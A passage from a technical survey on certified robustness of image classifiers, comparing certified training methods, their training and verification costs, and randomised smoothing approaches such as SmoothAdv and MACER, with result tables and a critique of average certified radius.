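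Tuning on the test images also inflates all these results somewhat. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, the fronts got worse for every method at 2/255 and in most cases at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop.

The search also excluded networks with very low certified accuracy, so the curves stop before adversarial training. No curve runs from PGD training to pure IBP with every setting tuned.

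### Training and verification time

Training on bounds need not take longer than training on attacks. The table gives the hours that Mao and colleagues report for training and certifying each network. They used a different graphics processor for the 8/255 task than for the other two, so the times are comparable only within a task.

| Training | 2/255, train | 2/255, certify | 8/255, train | 8/255, certify | TinyImageNet, train | TinyImageNet, certify |
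|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8 | – | 18 | – | 28 | – |
| IBP | 3 | 36 | 3 | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 8 | 53 | 6 | 6 | 56 | 4 |
| TAPS | 31 | 31 | 9 | 11 | 78 | 4 |
| SABR | 7 | 44 | 11 | 18 | 31 | 5 |
| STAPS | 13 | 83 | 28 | 12 | 92 | 7 |
| MTL-IBP | 10 | 75 | 6 | 16 | 42 | 1 |

IBP trains faster than PGD on every task because it requires no attack. The hybrids add an attack to the bounds, but MTL-IBP's attack has only a single step, so at 8/255 it took a third as long to train as PGD. At 2/255, verification usually takes several times as long as training.

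The one-hour figure for certifying MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet looks too low. The accuracies imply that 76 images remained undecided, and at 1,000 seconds each, these alone would take 21 hours unless the verifier stopped early.

The missing entries for PGD reflect how long adversarially trained networks can take to verify. At 2/255, about 7,240 test images withstand the attack. If the verifier ran for 1,000 seconds on each without reaching an answer, it would take about 84 days.

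Even with much faster processors, Kaulen and colleagues needed an average of 47 seconds per image to verify their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, compared with 7 seconds for IBP. Verifying the whole MTL-IBP front took 1,311 hours. Lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and gave nearly the same front. They recommend that research focus on networks that are quick to verify rather than on using longer time limits to verify a few more images.

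### The comparison that is missing

None of these comparisons includes the data-dependent norm penalty of Roth and colleagues, and no one seems to have published a test of networks trained with this penalty using a modern verifier. Any claim about their certified accuracy is therefore an inference.

Under the conditions of Roth and colleagues' theorem, the penalty is equivalent to adversarial training, and neither objective rewards tight bounds. A seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with the penalty should therefore be about as hard to certify as one trained with PGD, so branch and bound would certify almost no images at 2/255.

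This prediction could be wrong. The theorem equates the two objectives, but training on them may still reach different weights. On shallow MNIST networks, the related Cross-Lipschitz penalty led to higher certified accuracy than adversarial training. One could test the prediction by training the same architecture both ways, matching the networks' accuracy under attack, and running α,β-CROWN on both.

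The evidence on layer-wise norm control has a different gap. Mao and colleagues limit their benchmark to the ∞-norm because, they write, no scalable deterministic method of certified training exists for other norms, but Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt certify 2-norm perturbations on ImageNet.

Results for the 2-norm and the ∞-norm can be roughly compared on CIFAR-10, because a 2-norm certificate at radius 108/255, a common test radius for Lipschitz networks, is almost an ∞-norm certificate at radius 2/255. The comparison puts Lipschitz networks at a disadvantage, since the 2-norm ball also contains many perturbations that the ∞-norm model does not allow.

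### What a certified accuracy leaves out

Certified accuracy on a test set is a good estimate of certified accuracy on new images of the same kind, but it does not show which individual predictions are certifiably robust. That requires running the verifier on each new image, which can take minutes for the hybrids.

The proof also covers only perturbations within the chosen ball. Rotating an image or shifting it by a few pixels usually changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of image corruption absent from the training data. Adversarial and certified training both helped against local changes such as blur and noise, but neither helped when the brightness of the whole image changed.

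Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, an opinion paper on certificates and security, that the usual description of a certificate is misleading even within the ball. The verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same within the certified radius, whether or not that answer is right, so a classifier that always gives the same answer would get a certificate for every input. Papers tend to describe the radius instead as a limit on how close the nearest adversarial example can be.

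This causes no confusion in research, because certified accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly, and the test set includes the correct labels. But a deployed system has no labels, and its input may already be the result of an attack.

The two-neuron network shows how an adversarial example can receive a certificate. Suppose an attacker moves the input from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, −0.9). The margin there is −0.4, so the network's answer is wrong, and it stays wrong under any further change of less than 0.2 per coordinate. A verifier given only the altered input would certify the wrong answer at any radius below 0.2.

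But this attacker had to move the input by 0.9. If attackers can change each coordinate by at most ε, and the received input has a certificate of radius ε, then the original input lies inside the certified ball and the model must give it the same prediction, so an attack cannot have changed the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant against an attacker with a known limit, but object that it may still be wrong and that the input may still have been attacked. Their objection is therefore strongest when no one can be sure that attackers respect the limit, as is normal in security.

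They also warn that certificates can help attackers. A published radius shows how far an attacker has to move an input before the model's answer can change, so the attacker can skip everything closer when searching for an adversarial example. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

More broadly, they worry that users who hear of a guarantee may drop other protections, although these certificates do not cover threats such as stolen models or backdoors planted during training. The field's language can encourage this. Kaulen and colleagues, for instance, write that certified training is used to obtain "provably safe neural networks", but the proofs concern small changes to individual images.

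## Adversarial training and certificates from random noise

The certificates in the earlier sections are all computed from a network's weights, so adversarial training could make a large network resist attacks while a verifier could still prove almost nothing about its robustness. Randomised smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from a network and certifies it using only the network's predictions on randomly perturbed copies of an input. With this certificate, adversarial training directly raises certified accuracy, provided the attack targets the smoothed classifier.

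### Voting on noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f returns most often on x + η, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Suppose f returns the winning class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within a 2-norm distance of

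R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Since the other classes share the remaining votes, one can set p_B = 1 − p_A, which gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With noise of σ = 0.5 and a proved vote share of at least 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with two shares can still certify a radius when the winning share is a half or less, where the simpler formula certifies nothing. For example, shares of 0.4 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.26.

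The proof uses the worst case, which is the base classifier that has a vote share of p_A at x and loses votes fastest as x moves. This classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the movement. After a move of length r, its share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, this share falls from 0.9 to 0.5 at r = 0.64. Every other base classifier with the same share at x keeps at least as many votes, so g cannot change its answer at any smaller r. No larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone.

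Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the same radius from a Lipschitz constant by proving that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Certificates from layer norms also use a Lipschitz constant, but one that comes from the weight matrices. With smoothing, the constant depends only on the noise, so the inner layers need no bounds and the base classifier can have any architecture.

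For the two-neuron network at (0.5, 0), the margin stays positive with probability 0.89 under noise of σ = 0.5, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 0.62. The network itself can change its answer at a distance of 0.5. At (0.5, −0.55), for example, the network is wrong and the smoothed classifier is provably right. The guarantee therefore applies only to the smoothed classifier, and anyone who relies on it has to take a vote over noisy copies of every input. Adding a cancelling pair of neurons can ruin an interval bound, but it doesn't change the function or the votes, so the radius stays at 0.62.

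### A guarantee backed by samples

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a deep network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit on its share. If the limit is above one half, they certify the corresponding radius. Otherwise, they abstain. For the limit to reach 0.9, the class needs about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes.

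They set the probability of a false certificate to at most 0.1% per image, so one should allow for about ten false certificates in a test set of 10,000 images. The deterministic certificates in earlier sections need no such allowance.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the proved share is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius of 1.0, however robust the classifier is. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

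Certification took 15 seconds per image for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by moving an input to where the vote is nearly tied. The sampling procedure will then often abstain, even though the smoothed classifier's true answer stays the same within the certified radius.

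### Attacking the smoothed classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the base classifier classifies noisy images well. On CIFAR-10, a typical noise vector with σ = 0.25 has length 14, while the largest certifiable radius is 0.95. Ordinary training doesn't include images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of the test images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. A perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

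Salman and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the paper on the convex relaxation barrier, replaced the noisy images with noisy adversarial examples. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier. Let F be the probability that the base network gives the correct class. The attack looks for the point x′ in the ball that maximises

−log( average of F(x′ + η) over the noise ).

It estimates the gradient using one to eight noisy copies of the input, takes several PGD steps, and then trains the base network on noisy copies of the resulting point. It uses the same noise for every attack step and for the weight update.

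Taking the logarithm before averaging changes what the attack targets. An attack that maximises the average of −log F looks for an input that the base network misclassifies under noise, an approach Cohen and colleagues had tried with little success. Suppose the network gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two noisy copies of an input. Lowering the second to 0.001 raises the average of −log F from 1.2 to 3.5, but lowers the average probability only from 0.50 to 0.45. The attack can therefore increase its objective substantially by changing a copy that the network already misclassifies.

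At a radius of 0.5, the best networks from SmoothAdv had a certified accuracy of 58% on CIFAR-10, compared with 43% for the best networks trained with noise alone. The figures were 38% and 22% at a radius of 1.0, and 18% and 7% at 2.0. SmoothAdv's certified accuracies were higher than the noise-trained classifiers' accuracies under attack, so adversarial training had made the smoothed classifiers more robust as well as easier to certify.

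Ordinary PGD training of the base network, with or without noise added to the adversarial examples, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv. Attacking the base network finds that network's weak points, but the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier.

On CIFAR-10, a 2-norm radius of 0.435 covers all changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of the images at that radius, with 86.2% clean accuracy, while the best deterministic methods certify about 65% at 2/255. But the 68.2% comes from the best of all their networks, some of which were trained with extra data from ImageNet or 500,000 unlabelled images. Without extra data, they certified 73% at a radius of 0.25 and 58% at 0.5, which suggests about 62% at 0.435. At 8/255, smoothing certified about 24%, compared with about 35% for the deterministic methods.

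### Differentiating through the radius

The formula for R contains only averages, so training can also maximise the certificate itself. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, do this without any attack. A count of votes jumps when a noisy copy changes class and has no useful gradient, so they average the network's class probabilities instead. The same theorem holds for these averages. Let z_y be the average for the correct class and z_r the highest average for a rival. The loss is

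−log z_y + (λσ/2) · max(0, γ − [Φ⁻¹(z_y) − Φ⁻¹(z_r)]),

where the second term applies only to images that the smoothed classifier gets right.

The cap γ keeps the gradient bounded. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is 5.7 at 0.9 but almost 300 at 0.999, so without a cap, images with nearly unanimous votes would dominate training. Zhai and colleagues set γ to 8, which corresponds to a radius of 4σ. With σ = 0.5 and λ = 4, the penalty is 5.4 for averages of 0.9 and 0.1, and falls to 4.7 if the averages improve to 0.95 and 0.05.

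The tables give certified accuracy by 2-norm radius, first for CIFAR-10 and then for ImageNet. Within each data set, all methods use the same architecture. A radius of 0 gives the accuracy on unperturbed images, and a dash marks radii that 100,000 samples cannot certify.

| σ | Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise only | 75% | 60% | 43% | 26% | – | – | – |
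| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | MACER | 81% | 71% | 59% | 43% | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | Noise only | 65% | 54% | 41% | 32% | 23% | 9% | – |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 50% | 46% | 44% | 40% | 38% | 29% | – |
| 0.5 | MACER | 66% | 60% | 53% | 46% | 38% | 19% | – |
| 1.0 | Noise only | 47% | 39% | 34% | 28% | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 45% | 41% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 19% |
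| 1.0 | MACER | 45% | 41% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 18% |

| σ | Training | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise only | 67% | 49% | – | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 65% | 56% | – | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | MACER | 68% | 57% | – | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | Noise only | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | – | – |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 54% | 49% | 43% | 37% | – | – |
| 0.5 | MACER | 64% | 53% | 43% | 31% | – | – |
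| 1.0 | Noise only | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 40% | 37% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 20% |
| 1.0 | MACER | 48% | 43% | 36% | 30% | 25% | 14% |

MACER is usually ahead at small radii and SmoothAdv at large ones, partly because of which SmoothAdv networks were compared. For each noise level, Zhai and colleagues took the network with the largest average radius from the hundreds that Salman and colleagues had released. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that network was trained against attacks of length 2.0, more than smoothing can certify at that noise level. Salman and colleagues had found that training against larger attacks lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. If one picks the best network for each radius, SmoothAdv matches or beats MACER at every CIFAR-10 radius tested except 0.5, where MACER leads by 59% to 58%. This comparison favours SmoothAdv,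 though, because it had far more networks to pick from.

### Why the attack works as well as the certificate here

Smoothing gives similar results whether the training signal is an attack or a certificate, whereas with interval bounds that choice largely determined the outcome.

An interval bound depends on both the function and how the weights represent it, and an attack cannot detect the representation. The smoothing radius depends only on the vote shares at x. MACER raises the average probability of the correct class at x, while SmoothAdv raises it at a nearby point where it is lower. If the attack finds the lowest value in the ball, the average at x must be at least that high. Raising this lowest value therefore raises a lower bound on the average that determines the certificate.

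Some of MACER's gain does not come from its radius term. Zhai and colleagues also ran their method with λ = 0, which removes that term but keeps the 16 noisy copies per image and the long training schedule. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 43% for Cohen and colleagues' network, 51% for MACER without the radius term and 59% with it, so the term accounted for about half of the improvement.

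The clearer advantage of MACER is speed. The table gives training times at σ = 0.25 on the same machine.

| Data set | Noise only | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3 hours | 82.9 hours | 61.6 hours |
| ImageNet | 53.9 hours | 193.1 hours | 117.9 hours |

On CIFAR-10, MACER trained for 440 epochs and SmoothAdv for 150. When MACER was also limited to 150 epochs, it took 21 hours and matched SmoothAdv's 57% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but reached only 42% at 0.75, compared with SmoothAdv's 47%. This SmoothAdv network was particularly slow to train because it used eight noisy copies and ten attack steps. Zhai and colleagues list the same training time, 82.9 hours, for the SmoothAdv network at σ = 0.5, although that one used only two copies. MACER's fourfold speed advantage at σ = 0.5 is therefore probably an overestimate.

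### Spectral norms in a smoothed classifier

The formula for the smoothing radius contains no operator norm, so a norm penalty can improve the radius only indirectly, by raising the vote shares or by letting the network tolerate more noise. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) give a theory of the second effect in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*. Their classifier adds Gaussian noise to both the weights and the input and takes a majority vote over both.

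They bound its error on new data, under perturbations within a certified radius, by the training error at a chosen margin plus a complexity term. That term increases with the spectral norms of the layers. The radius is

√( −2Ψ · ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) ),

where Ψ is a noise variance that the proof allows. Larger layer norms make Ψ smaller, because the same noise then moves the network's outputs further. The theory therefore favours small norms for both accuracy and robustness, if everything else stays equal.

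The certificates use the noise variance σ² in place of Ψ. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the resulting formula gives a radius of 0.51, compared with 0.64 from Cohen and colleagues' formula. Cohen and colleagues' theorem also covers random base classifiers, so the larger radius should be valid here too.

Computing every layer's spectral norm during training is slow, so Jin and colleagues penalise a quantity that is faster to compute. They remove the ReLUs, which turns the network into the single matrix W = Wₙ⋯W₁. The squared spectral norm of a matrix is at most the largest row sum of |WWᵀ|, which depends on the lengths of the rows of W and the cosines of the angles between them. Weight decay already limits the lengths, so the penalty is the sum of the absolute cosines. When the input noise is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, each cosine equals the correlation between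 two outputs of the linear network, which is easy to estimate from noisy inputs. Computing the penalty once per epoch added between 0.5% and 3.3% to training time.

Small cosines in the product do not guarantee small norms in the layers. For example, the two diagonal layers from the section on layer norms multiply to the identity matrix. Its rows are perpendicular, so the penalty is as low as possible, even though the product of the layer norms is 4. In small fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a stronger penalty reduced the product of the layer norms, but too strong a penalty also reduced training accuracy.

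The penalty improved certified accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Jin and colleagues call the increase in radius modest and show it only in plots. They say their results are not comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues, SmoothAdv or MACER, because the classifiers differ. It is therefore unknown whether the penalty would improve either of the stronger training methods.

### The trouble with average certified radius

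Much of the research on smoothing ranks methods by average certified radius, the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as 0. Zhai and colleagues based their claim to outperform SmoothAdv on this measure, averaging 0.726 against SmoothAdv's 0.709 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily high average certified radius.

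A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right on a tenth of the images. All its votes agree, so those images get the maximum radius of 3.8σ. At σ = 2.5, its average radius over all images is 0.95, higher than that of any CIFAR-10 network in the table above.

The measure also increases with improvements on easy images. Raising a vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to the radius, as much as raising another image's share from 0.50 to 0.78. The measure also depends on the number of noisy copies per image. Using 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 lowers the maximum radius from 3.8σ to about 2.5σ, which mostly affects the easiest images.

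Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods raised the average certified radius while consistently making hard images less robust. For example, SmoothAdv at σ = 0.5 raised the average radius from 0.491 to 0.709 compared with training on noise alone, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 fell from 54% to 46%. To test their explanation, they discarded hard training images and gave more weight to easy ones. Their networks reached the best average radius on CIFAR-10 at the time.

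They recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set instead. This shows how the vote share varies across images, and readers can use it to compute the certified accuracy at any radius.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Cullen and colleagues still described the form of guarantee that Cohen and colleagues introduced as the best-performing one for smoothing. The base classifiers have changed more. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, an image-generation model first removes the noise from each copy, so the classifier receives a nearly clean image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the remaining difference between denoised and clean images. On ImageNet, it reports certified accuracies of 74% at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5. The SmoothAdv networks in the table reached at most 56%, 43% and 37%. The newer system also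 contains a diffusion model, so the gain is not due to better classifier training alone.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method intended to avoid most of the sampling. The method approximates the network by a linear function near the input and uses this approximation to calculate the effect of the noise. The paper reports certification almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing, and CIFAR-10 accuracies of 84.3% at a 1-norm radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0. The best earlier method in its comparison fell from 69.8% to 29.2% over the same range.

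Like a gradient penalty at the data point, a linear approximation can miss a steep drop nearby. For the steep network from the earlier section, a linear approximation at (0.5, 0) predicts that every noisy copy is classified correctly, but the true share under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 is only 62%. A vote share calculated from such an approximation therefore supports a certificate only with a bound on the approximation error.
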